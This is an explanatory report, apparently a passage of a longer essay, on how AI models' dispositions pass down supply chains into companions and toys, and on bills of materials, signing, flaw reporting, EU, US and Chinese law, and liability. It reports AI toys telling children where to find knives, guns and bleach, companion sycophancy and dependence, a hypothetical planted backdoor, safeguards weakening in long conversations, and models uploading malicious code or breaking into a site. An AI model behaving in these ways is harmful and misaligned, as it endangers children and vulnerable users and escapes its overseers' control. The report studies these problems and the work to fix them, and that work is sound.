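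Both retailers first gave general replies about complying with the law and supporting safety. By 3 December, Amazon had removed a number of AI toys, according to *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). It also told PIRG that brands selling AI toys must get approval in advance and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay welcomed this, but said that Amazon had missed a few toys and that it was unclear how the approval would work. AI companions for adults stayed on sale.

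Amazon's decision covered products from Alilo, GoLabs, Curio and Miko, even though Curio's and Miko's toys had been more careful than Kumma in 2025. That seems harsh on the companies that had put more work into their safeguards. Unlike a model's developer, a retailer can stop selling a toy even if the model inside is a downloaded copy that nobody can recall. It can do little about toys already sold, which is why the groups also asked for warnings and refunds. It also can't stop a company from selling through its own website, as FoloToy did with Kumma in 2025.

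### How much of the blame belongs to the model?

Kumma gave dangerous information on models from two different suppliers, which suggests that FoloToy's own safeguards were weak. Curio's rocket also suggests this if it ran on an OpenAI model, because it behaved much better than Kumma did on OpenAI's GPT-4o. But Curio names both OpenAI and Perplexity, only in the small print, and doesn't say which model it uses, so the rocket may have run on something quite different. Murray and colleagues also mention a *New York Times* article in which someone pressed another Curio toy harder and got it to reveal where to find guns and bleach.

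Between the two reports, FoloToy carried out its safety audit and, by its own account, moved to a newer model. Either change, or both together, could explain why its bear Kumma now ends unsuitable conversations. Separating their effects would require testing the old and new safeguards on each model with the same long conversations. FoloToy could do this if it still had access to both models, but PIRG could not do it from outside the company.

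The size of the improvement is uncertain too. PIRG presents its transcripts as samples, notes that the toys gave different answers to the same question on different occasions, and doesn't calculate failure rates. Suppose its researchers had ten long conversations with the new Kumma and all ten went well. By the method used earlier for Moss, the bear could still be failing in about one long conversation in four, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. PIRG's tests are much better at showing that a toy is unsafe than that it is safe, since one transcript can prove that a toy is capable of doing something harmful.

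The suppliers are responsible for a different part of the problem. OpenAI allowed GPT-4o into children's toys while holding that its models were unsuitable for children under 13, and it left the toy makers to make the model suitable for younger children. It also knew about the weakness that Kumma displayed. In August 2025, three months before PIRG's report, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This disposition was conditional, but OpenAI had disclosed it, so FoloToy could have read the statement and tested for the weakness by talking to its bear for an hour.

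Most of the other failures were no harder to find. In a statement published by Fairplay, Cross argues that toy companies could easily have spotted many of them if they had looked more diligently. The transcripts support her. The researchers had no access to weights or system prompts and used no specialist tools. Kumma revealed where to find knives when asked directly, a fault that a maker could have found in an afternoon.

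Alilo has the weakest excuse of any company in the case. Its bunny was still discussing the same topics nearly a year after PIRG publicly reported them. By then it no longer mattered much whether the behavior came from the model or from Alilo's own software, because the company knew about it, charged a monthly fee for the chatbot, and could have changed the model, added a stronger filter or switched the service off.

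## Which methods of software supply-chain assurance carry over to models?

Alilo learned that its bunny talked about sex because a consumer group bought one, tested it and published the results. Software companies have more systematic ways to report problems. They list the components in their products, assign identifiers to known security holes, and tell customers which products each hole affects. Standards bodies and governments are now adapting these methods to AI models. The methods that deal with files carry over fairly well, but those that deal with faults mostly don't, because a disposition isn't much like a bug.

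### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a product's components, with their versions and suppliers. When someone finds a security flaw in version 2.3 of a software library, a company can search its lists for that version instead of asking every engineer. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security group OWASP and the standards body Ecma. Both now have fields for models and datasets, including the earlier models a model was derived from.

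The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the member countries' security agencies, published voluntary guidance in May on what such a list should contain for an AI system. It suggests about 50 elements. Those for models include the producer, version and licence, a hash (a short string that identifies the exact file), and a description covering the model's lineage and known weaknesses. An AI system also needs an ordinary SBOM for the rest of its software. The latest government advice on that is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published in July with its partners abroad.

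In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object that a list of "minimum elements" can't serve as a minimum if nobody has to include them. They also find some elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. They would start with a shorter list and have producers record what they don't know as "known unknowns". There would be many, because the biggest commercial developers treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets. Several companies already sell tools for making AI bills of materials, but Friedman and Leiserson describe the practice as nascent.

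In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a free OWASP tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. Every list had the required structure, but the fields for limitations and safety risks mostly contained little or nothing. The tool can use only what it finds on a model's page, and it may overlook limitations described in ordinary prose. Still, Lowtide could expect such a list to identify a model but seldom to describe how it behaves.

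### Provenance and signatures

Build provenance is a record of how someone produced a finished file, including the source code, tools and machines they used. The main standard for software is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). A customer can sometimes check the record by rebuilding the program from the same source and comparing the two files. Nobody can check a foundation model that way, because training is too expensive to repeat and too random to produce the same weights twice.

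Google (2023) suggested extending SLSA to models, but progress has been slow. A talk listed for an October conference of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) still described models as outside the established provenance frameworks. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose that developers sign statements about the data, code, settings and hardware behind each training run. The deployer's software would check these statements before a model entered its systems, then allow, quarantine or block the model. They have outlined how to test the idea but haven't reported results.

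Even a complete provenance record would help more with explaining a disposition than with predicting it. OpenAI needed its training records to find the source of the goblins, but a deployer that read those records beforehand would probably not have predicted them.

Signing is further along. The publisher calculates a hash for every file in the model and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the list, then recalculate the hashes. If somebody has altered a single weight, the hashes won't match. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for this. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and OpenSSF reports that the format has also been integrated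 into Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site.

A signature would protect Lowtide if a host or download site swapped the file. It wouldn't help with a rented model, because Lowtide never receives the file and can only test the model's identity from its outputs. A signature also doesn't show how a model will behave. If the hobbyist hid a gambling backdoor in the role-play model and then signed it, the signature would still be valid, because the file is the one the hobbyist published.

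*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, but notes that developers can sign other claims, such as a test score. An upstream developer could sign a statement that version 2.1 of its model encouraged dependence in 3% of test conversations. Lowtide would then know who made the claim and which file it was about, but would still have to judge whether the test was any good. Once the hobbyist fine-tunes the model, the result no longer applies, and the new file needs its own tests and signature.

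### Numbers for flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known security flaw a number, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw in the same way. A VEX notice (short for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) states whether a flaw affects a particular product. If a program contains a faulty library but never uses the faulty part, its maker can issue a VEX notice to tell customers that the program isn't affected.

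NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should almost never receive CVE numbers. CVE policy defines a vulnerability as a weakness that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a bias in a model's answers usually breaks none of these. NVIDIA makes one possible exception, for training data that someone has poisoned to plant a backdoor. The hobbyist's gambling backdoor might therefore qualify for a number, but a tendency to flatter lonely people would not.

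For any proposed CVE number, NVIDIA suggests asking whether the model has failed in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that a number would help people find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks both answers are nearly always no, because the usual attacks work on all models. The flattering version of GPT-4o is an exception on the second question. Its flattery violated no security property, but the problem was specific to one version, and OpenAI fixed it by going back to the previous one. That is a good argument for numbering dispositions somewhere, even if the CVE list is the wrong place.

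The people who run CVE seem to share much of NVIDIA's view. Minutes from the CVE Board (2025) describe a draft playbook on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers, and record that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the programme has given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities that their models discover in certain software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires reproducible evidence and asks for the affected versions and, where feasible, a fix. The pilot covers flaws that Claude finds in other people's software but makes no provision for Claude's own dispositions.

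VEX notices for AI components are still at the research stage. *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (2026) describes a system that generates them from a bill of materials and evidence of what the product actually runs. That evidence changed the verdict for 31% of the AI-specific components, in some cases because the product never used the prompt in question. The system dealt with security holes, which have a definite place in the software, unlike a model's hidden dispositions.

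### Reporting a flaw to the right people

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting problems with AI. The paper's definition of a flaw includes behaviour that violates a stated or implied policy, so an AI companion that talks its users out of seeing friends would count. The 12 systems vary widely in what they accept, their forms have from seven to 53 fields, and only three allow anonymous reports.

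Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models could have the same flaw. Since models from different companies often make the same mistakes, a flaw that one developer has quietly fixed may remain in other companies' models.

Their alternative, FLARE-AI, produces a machine-readable report from a single form and sends it to the developers, security agencies and flaw databases the reporter selects. It has a public demo, and several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it. But it does not yet address flaws that spread through fine-tuning or APIs, which are the kind Lowtide inherits. Its creators leave these to future work.

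### A record for Moss

Wang, Iranzad and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, asked how to warn companies about a problem in a model further up the chain. They began with PLIP, a model for medical images. Its developers had trained it partly on 32,000 images from LAION-5B, a huge public collection in which researchers later found hundreds of known child abuse images. The images used to train PLIP may or may not have included any of these. Wang and colleagues looked for other medical models that relied on PLIP and identified at least four. The search took more than 60 hours because they had to read papers and model cards one at a time.

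The Unified Model Record (UMR) is a proposed shared public collection of machine-readable records about models. Each record has a version number, links to the models and datasets used to make the model, and test results. When someone flags a model, software could follow the links and alert the owners of everything built on it. The record for a fine-tuned model could reuse most of its parent's record. In 2024 the UMR was a proof of concept with a little over 50 records.

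The table sketches a record for Moss, combining the UMR's design with elements from the G7 list. The details are as fictional as Moss.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| System and version | Moss 4.2.0, 1 December 2026 |
| Producer | Lowtide, with an address for safety reports |
| Model | The hobbyist's role-play model, version 1.3 |
| Parent | The upstream developer's open-weight model, version 2.1 |
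| Fine-tuning data | 40,000 role-play conversations |
| Host and file | An 8-bit copy at the hosting service, with its hash |
| Persona | System prompt 18, with its hash; memory and filters on |
| Intended use | Evening conversation with adults; no medical advice |
| Tests | 300 conversations of sixty exchanges; 6 failures |
| Known limitations | Agrees too readily with sad users |
| Known unknowns | Who or what wrote the role-play conversations; effects on users over months |

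The G7 list has no element for a persona, so Lowtide would have to list the system prompt under the general system components. This gap is awkward because the test results apply only to this model with this prompt. The hash lets Lowtide show which prompt it tested without publishing Moss's script.

The host's entry matters too, because an 8-bit copy is a different file from the one the hobbyist published. It has a different hash, and the hobbyist's signature doesn't cover it. Lowtide has to trust the host's account of where the copy came from, or test the copy.

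### How a disposition differs from a bug

A programmer who finds a bug can usually identify the lines that cause it, change them, and rerun the old tests to check that nothing else broke. Researchers have sometimes located the weights most closely tied to a model's behaviour, such as political censorship, but they have no dependable way to do this for clinginess or flattery. Fixing a model usually means training it further or returning to an earlier version.

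Further training can make other behaviour worse, as the mixed results for Sonnet 5.5 suggest. This makes version numbers less reliable for models than for software, where a step from 2.1.0 to 2.1.1 normally means a small repair that shouldn't disturb anything built on top. A developer that retrains a model to be less clingy can't promise that Moss will sound the same, or that he won't become more agreeable about heart tablets.

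Personas make VEX notices harder to write. A software company can often read its own code to find out whether it uses the faulty part of a library. Lowtide can't tell from its prompt whether the persona of an old lighthouse keeper brings out the model's clinginess, so it has to run test conversations, which give only an estimate of the failure rate. An honest notice would state the prompt and the number and length of the conversations, where a software company might write "not affected".

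Fixing the parent model also doesn't fix its derivatives. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) provides good evidence that warnings often don't reach the people who build on a model. It examined 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had publicly flagged, for example because loading the file could run hidden code. Public software projects still referred to 3,757 of them, or 22.1%. The flagged models also had 419 fine-tuned derivatives and appeared in more than 1,200 deployed applications. One flagged model, a text sentiment classifier, had more than 655,000 downloads, 24 derivatives and 82 public applications.

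Nguyen and colleagues studied unsafe model files. When they looked for common patterns in the code that used these models, they found no sign that developers were checking where a model came from. A reference in code doesn't prove that the model is still running, and the study didn't cover unwanted dispositions. But if developers overlook a warning that a file might take over their computer, they will probably also overlook a warning that a model tends to flatter users.

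### Following one warning down the chain

Suppose the upstream developer discovers that version 2.1 of its model starts to encourage dependence after about forty exchanges, mostly when playing an affectionate character. The developer, which offers the model both through its own API and as a download, tries to warn everyone.

| Who should hear | Record that leads to them | Where the warning can fail |
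|---|---|---|
| Companies renting the model | The developer's customer accounts | If the developer never asked what they were building, it can't pick out the companion companies |
| Other developers and flaw databases | A FLARE-AI report | The developer has to be willing to tell its competitors |
| The hobbyist | The download site's family tree of models | The hobbyist may have moved on and stopped reading messages |
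| The hosting service | Its inventory of models | A search for the faulty file's hash won't find a fine-tuned copy |
| Lowtide | Moss's record, through the entry for the parent | The developer can't find a private record, and Lowtide may not have made one |
| Moss's users | None | Lowtide has to decide whether to tell them |

The family tree also doesn't always specify how each model differs from its parent. A compressed copy probably has the same disposition, whereas a heavily retrained model might not, so the developer would want to contact the owners of compressed copies first. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) shows how much of this information is missing on Hugging Face. When its method filled in the missing labels, the number of chains that researchers could trace rose from 31,795 to 131,788. Those labels are a program's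 estimates, but they are good enough for deciding whom to contact.

Suppose the hobbyist reads the message and passes it on. Somebody at Lowtide still has to notice the email, because the warning has no CVE number and software that scans Lowtide's components for known vulnerabilities won't flag it. The company then runs its 300 long conversations and finds that Moss encourages dependence in 12 of them.

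A month later the upstream developer releases version 2.2, which behaves better. Before Moss can improve, the hobbyist has to repeat the role-play training on the new version, the host has to install the result, and Lowtide has to test it from the beginning. The process is most likely to stop at the retraining step, because the hobbyist has no contract with Lowtide and may have lost interest in role-play models. If Lowtide rented the model directly from the developer, the developer could email Lowtide the same day and later offer it the new version, although Lowtide would still have to retest Moss.

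### Why the records are still worth keeping

The best reply to all this is that Lowtide can act on a warning without a repaired model. It can add an instruction to Moss's prompt, have him say goodnight before the fortieth exchange, or switch to the second model it has already tested. A record that connects Moss to version 2.1 is also useful, even if it doesn't describe his behaviour, because Lowtide then knows to test him again.

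Finding affected products without records is slow. Wang and colleagues needed at least two hours for each model they checked. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* describes an IBM language model with 146 derivatives. At that rate, checking them all would take one person more than seven working weeks. A search of good records could produce the list in minutes, though it would miss every derivative whose owner hadn't recorded the parent model.

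The delay matters because Moss keeps talking to users in the meantime. If he encouraged dependence in 4% of his 20,000 daily conversations, that would be about 800 conversations a day. Hearing about the problem three weeks earlier would give Lowtide the chance to prevent nearly 17,000 of them.

Friedman and Leiserson accept that a bill of materials can't fully capture how a system behaves, but they consider lineage critical for tracing inherited characteristics. Until the formats settle, they suggest, customers and governments could require producers to know what is in their products and to answer questions about it. The payment card industry already has a similar requirement that companies keep an inventory of third-party software components. Lowtide could write the first version of such a record in an afternoon and update it in a few minutes whenever the prompt, host or model changed. The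 most valuable entry is probably the parent model, which Lowtide depends on the hobbyist to identify correctly.

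## What does the law require of upstream developers and deployers?

So far, Lowtide has depended on the goodwill of the hobbyist and the upstream developer for information about its own product. EU law gives companies like Lowtide a right to some documents, but those documents need to include very little about behaviour. American and Chinese laws on AI companions do regulate behaviour, and they bind the company that runs the companion, regardless of who trained the model. If Moss harms someone anyway, liability law determines which company pays.

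### Why Lowtide is a "provider" in the EU

The EU's AI Act defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. It defines a deployer as one that uses an AI system under its own authority. Lowtide sells Moss under its own brand, so it is normally the provider of an AI system. A care home that set Moss up for its residents would be the deployer. The upstream developer is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model", the Act's term for a foundation model.

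A company can also become the provider of a model it didn't train. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, describe one way this can happen. Suppose Lowtide obtains a model outside the EU from a developer that has clearly excluded the EU market, and then sells Moss in Ireland. The Commission would treat Lowtide as the model's provider, and Lowtide would have to document the model's training despite knowing nothing about it.

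As the provider of a system, Lowtide must make sure users know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, Lowtide must also mark Moss's output as artificial in a form that software can read. Systems already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marking.

The Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. A tutor that grades pupils can fall into this category, but a companion usually doesn't. A 2026 amendment postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by certain other EU laws, such as some toys.

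Article 5 of the Act already bans AI that uses manipulative techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. But it refers to "purposefully manipulative" techniques, so it may not cover a habit that Moss inherited and nobody intended.

### What upstream developers must disclose

Article 53(1)(b) requires model providers to give documentation to companies that intend to build on the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own legal duties. Providers may still protect trade secrets. *Annex XII* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the minimum contents, which the table applies to Moss.

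| Required item | Would it reveal a disposition? |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks, and the kinds of system the model suits | Perhaps, if the developer advises against companions |
| Acceptable use policies | No, these are rules for customers |
| Release date and methods of distribution | No, though they help to identify the version |
| How the model works with outside hardware and software | No |
| Versions of related software | No |
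| Architecture and number of parameters | No |
| Type and format of inputs and outputs | No |
| Licence | No |
| Instructions, tools and infrastructure for building the model into a product | Only if the instructions include a warning |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | No, though it limits how much of a long conversation the model can take in |
| Type, origin and curation of the data for training and testing | Sometimes a clue, such as text written by another model |

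A developer could complete every item without mentioning that its model flatters sad users, since even the item on testing covers the test data and not the results.

The annex is only a minimum, however, and the general duty to explain the model's limitations still applies. If a developer knows that its model starts to encourage dependence after forty exchanges, a company building AI companions could reasonably argue that this is a limitation the developer must disclose. No EU court seems to have tested that argument.

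Article 53(1)(a) requires the developer to keep a separate file for the authorities that includes the results of its evaluations. Regulators could therefore ask for test results that Lowtide does not receive.

### The form and the right to ask

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Its *Model Documentation Form* specifies which information goes to the companies that build on a model and which only the authorities may request.

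| Information | Authorities, on request | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models it was fine-tuned from | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the training data includes synthetic data | Yes | Yes |
| Which models generated that data | Yes | No |
| What the training was designed to optimise for | Yes | No |
| Reasons for the main design choices | Yes | No |
| Measures to deal with bias in the data | Yes | No |
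| A hash or other proof of the model's authenticity | Yes | No |

Lowtide most needs the items in the lower rows. Training rewards produced the goblins and at least some of GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, so a company would want to know what the training rewarded. It would also want to know the identity of any teacher model, since Tang and Yen found that a teacher can pass on its attitude to risk. The form has no field for the results of behaviour tests.

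Lowtide can ask the developer for more information. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, includes a commitment to answer further requests from companies that build on the model if they need the information to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to their product, or to comply with the Act. The developer has 14 days to reply, except in unusual circumstances.

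A useful request would be specific, such as "Have you tested whether the model encourages dependence in conversations of more than forty exchanges, and what did you find?" The developer could refuse to reveal a trade secret, but it is hard to argue that a failure rate is one.

The commitment binds only developers that signed the chapter. In July 2025, Meta announced that it would not sign the Code, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security.

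That part covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Developers of these models send reports to the EU AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them. The reports must describe how the developer intends the model to behave, including how it weighs a system prompt against a user's instructions, according to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the Code also lists a model's "propensities", which are much the same as dispositions, as possible sources of systemic risk. Examples include lawlessness and discriminatory bias. But a systemic risk must be on the scale of the whole EU, so clinginess in one AI companion would rarely qualify.

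### When a fine-tuner takes on the model provider's duties

Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

Suppose the original developer trained Moss's model on 15 trillion tokens. The computing power used in training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Fine-tuning doesn't normally change the number of parameters, so the threshold is about 5 trillion tokens. Lowtide's 2,000 conversations, at 1,000 tokens each and repeated three times, come to 6 million tokens. Lowtide would have to do over 800,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. The hobbyist, with 40,000 conversations of the same length, also repeated three times, would have to do about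 42,000 times as much.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the European Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. Even a modifier that exceeds it has to document only the changes and the new data.

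This spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but the amount of computing power used in training is a poor predictor of how much a model's behaviour will change. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o hostile by training it on 6,000 examples, which takes far less computing power than any such threshold. Article 53 doesn't require the hobbyist to describe the role-play training, so Lowtide could receive accurate documents from everyone required to supply them and still not learn about that training.

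Another gap is that developers don't have to supply the Annex XII documents for a model without systemic risk if they release it under a free and open-source licence and make its weights, architecture and usage information public. They must still publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy.

DeepSeek-R1 probably qualifies for this exemption. Its licence is permissive, and DeepSeek trained the underlying V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. DeepSeek may therefore owe the companies that build on R1, the best-documented case of inherited censorship, only a summary of its training data.

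### Complaints and enforcement

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. It can now request documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases, it can ask a provider to withdraw a model. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

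The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

The AI Office has also opened a complaint channel for companies that build on other companies' models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says the channel covers failures to meet Articles 53 to 55, including inadequate documentation. If a developer ignored Lowtide's request about dependence, Lowtide could complain there. A small company might hesitate to report the supplier it depends on, particularly if it hasn't yet tested a second model. Enforcement against companies like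 Lowtide is less advanced because it falls largely to national authorities. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point would be.

### Laws on companions and toys

Laws made specifically for AI companions come closer to Moss's actual behaviour.

| Law | Main start date | Whom it binds | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | November 2025 | Operators of AI companions | Regular reminders that the companion isn't human, and a protocol for suicidal users |
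| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Operators of companion platforms | A notice if users could mistake the chatbot for a person, and a published protocol for suicidal users |
| China's companion rules | July 2026 | Companies that offer the services | No services that induce emotional dependence |
| California's SB 867 | January 2027 | Makers and sellers of toys for under-16s | No companion chatbots in the toys |
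| California's SB 1119 | July 2027 | Operators, mainly those that admit under-18s | Risk assessments and limits on specific behaviours |

In each case, a company that only supplies the underlying model appears to have no duty. For example, OpenAI is an operator when it offers an AI companion directly to the public, but when one of its API customers offers the companion, that customer is the operator.

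New York requires a reminder at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and again at least every three hours. California's SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). A deployer can meet most of the requirements of both laws with notices and a crisis protocol, without learning anything about the model's habits.

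SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, goes much further. The text the governor signed on 10 September requires an operator that admits children to take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). These include encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, claiming to have feelings, discouraging breaks and giving "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". A chatbot can inherit a disposition towards most of these behaviours from the model it is built on.

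*SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft of the law, traces sycophancy to post-training with human feedback, which the upstream developer normally does. The law nevertheless puts the duty on the operator. There is a good case for this because the operator chooses the persona and can see the conversations, but a company that rents a model usually can't retrain it to flatter less.

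The earlier draft also took a broader view of sycophancy, which included validating a user's wishes in order to keep them engaged, if this was likely to impair their judgement. The final wording mentions only praise and flattery. If Moss agreed with a teenager that she could safely stop taking her heart tablets, he would be sycophantic in the researchers' sense, but he might not have praised her. Lowtide's risk assessment would still have to cover the foreseeable physical harm.

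California considered a stricter standard in AB 1064, a 2025 bill that would have kept minors from using any AI companion foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviours, but the governor vetoed it. Almost every current model would probably fail that test, whereas a "reasonable measures" standard allows for a rare failure that a careful company didn't expect.

The new law also requires an operator to complete a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. A modification is substantial if it materially changes how the chatbot works or performs. Moving Moss to a new model could easily count, so the date the supplier set for retiring the old model would also be Lowtide's deadline for the assessment. If the supplier changed the model without saying so, Lowtide might release a modified Moss without knowing that it had to do an assessment.

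Lowtide can avoid most of these duties by checking users' ages and keeping under-18s out. If it doesn't check, it has to apply the main protections for children to everyone, including a default limit of one hour per session and two hours a day. Violations cost up to $5,000 per affected child if negligent and $15,000 if intentional. Independent audits begin in 2029, but smaller companies are exempt until 2032.

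SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties towards users an operator knows are minors, such as reminding them every three hours to take a break. The deletion appears to take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the main replacements do.

California's toy law prohibits making or selling a toy that contains a companion chatbot. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, describes the law as a four-year moratorium. The statute, in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), gives an end date of 1 January 2031 but no start date. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them, which here means 2027.

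The ban defines a toy as any physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured for use in play by children under 16". The word "marketed" should stop sellers from escaping the ban by listing a second, higher age. The definition of a companion chatbot is easier to get around, because it requires the ability to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. A manufacturer could erase the toy's memory after every conversation and argue that the ban no longer applies, even though the toy could still tell a child where to find the knives.

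### China's ban on emotional dependence

China's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, ban services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships", according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). On the same day, Alibaba's Qwen shut down its companion features. ByteDance's Doubao, which had more than 8 million custom characters in 2024, gave users three months to move theirs to another ByteDance app before deleting them.

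These closures show how companies may respond to a ban on an outcome that is hard to measure. Closing the feature was safer for them than trying to prove that none of several million characters made its user dependent. Because both companies train their own models, the closures don't show how China would divide responsibility between a developer and a separate deployer.

One student in Sixth Tone's report had talked to her character for more than five hours a day, the sort of dependence the rules aim to prevent. But she also credited it with pulling her out of self-doubt, and the shutdown felt to her like a breakup. Chen Yu, a researcher at Fudan University, thinks platforms should let users save their memories and move their characters instead of cutting them off abruptly.

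### Who has to report an incident?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the few American laws that bind upstream developers directly. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to report within 72 hours.

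SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. The definition covers, for example, a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic probably had no duty to report even Mythos 5's upload of a malicious package, since nobody was hurt and the company found no attempt at concealment. An AI companion deepening one user's isolation would be even less likely to qualify.

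EU law has a lower bar. Article 55, as reproduced in EduVerse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the Code gives developers 15 days to report serious harm to a person's health after learning that their model was involved. If Moss seriously harmed a user's health, the model's developer might first hear about it from Lowtide.

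These reports go to governments, and none of the three laws requires a developer to warn other companies using the same model. Governments also don't always learn of incidents before the public does. After OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

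### Garcia and the maker of a component

Someone harmed by a companion can sue the company that sold it. A California law stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it acted on its own (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Lowtide therefore couldn't use that defence for Moss, but it could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the upstream developer shared the blame.

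American courts have barely considered how to divide blame between upstream developers and deployers. The most important case so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google, alleging that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide because of his intense relationships with the platform's chatbots.

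Garcia argued that Google was liable as the maker of a component. A component supplier generally isn't responsible for every product that contains its component. It can be liable if the component itself is defective, or if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed this claim and most of the others to proceed. She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. A court deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish that Google had supplied a defective component. Google denied designing or managing any part of the app.

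The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, before trial and before any appeals court had reviewed the component theory. Other courts can therefore follow or ignore Judge Conway's reasoning.

The case also differs from Lowtide's situation in that Character.AI began with models it had trained itself. Its founders had developed chatbot technology at Google before they left, and Google later rehired them in a $2.7 billion deal. An upstream developer that rents out a model through an API, without knowing that Moss exists, could more easily argue that it took no part in his design. Moss's user would then have to show that the model itself was defective, which is difficult when thousands of other products use it without obvious harm.

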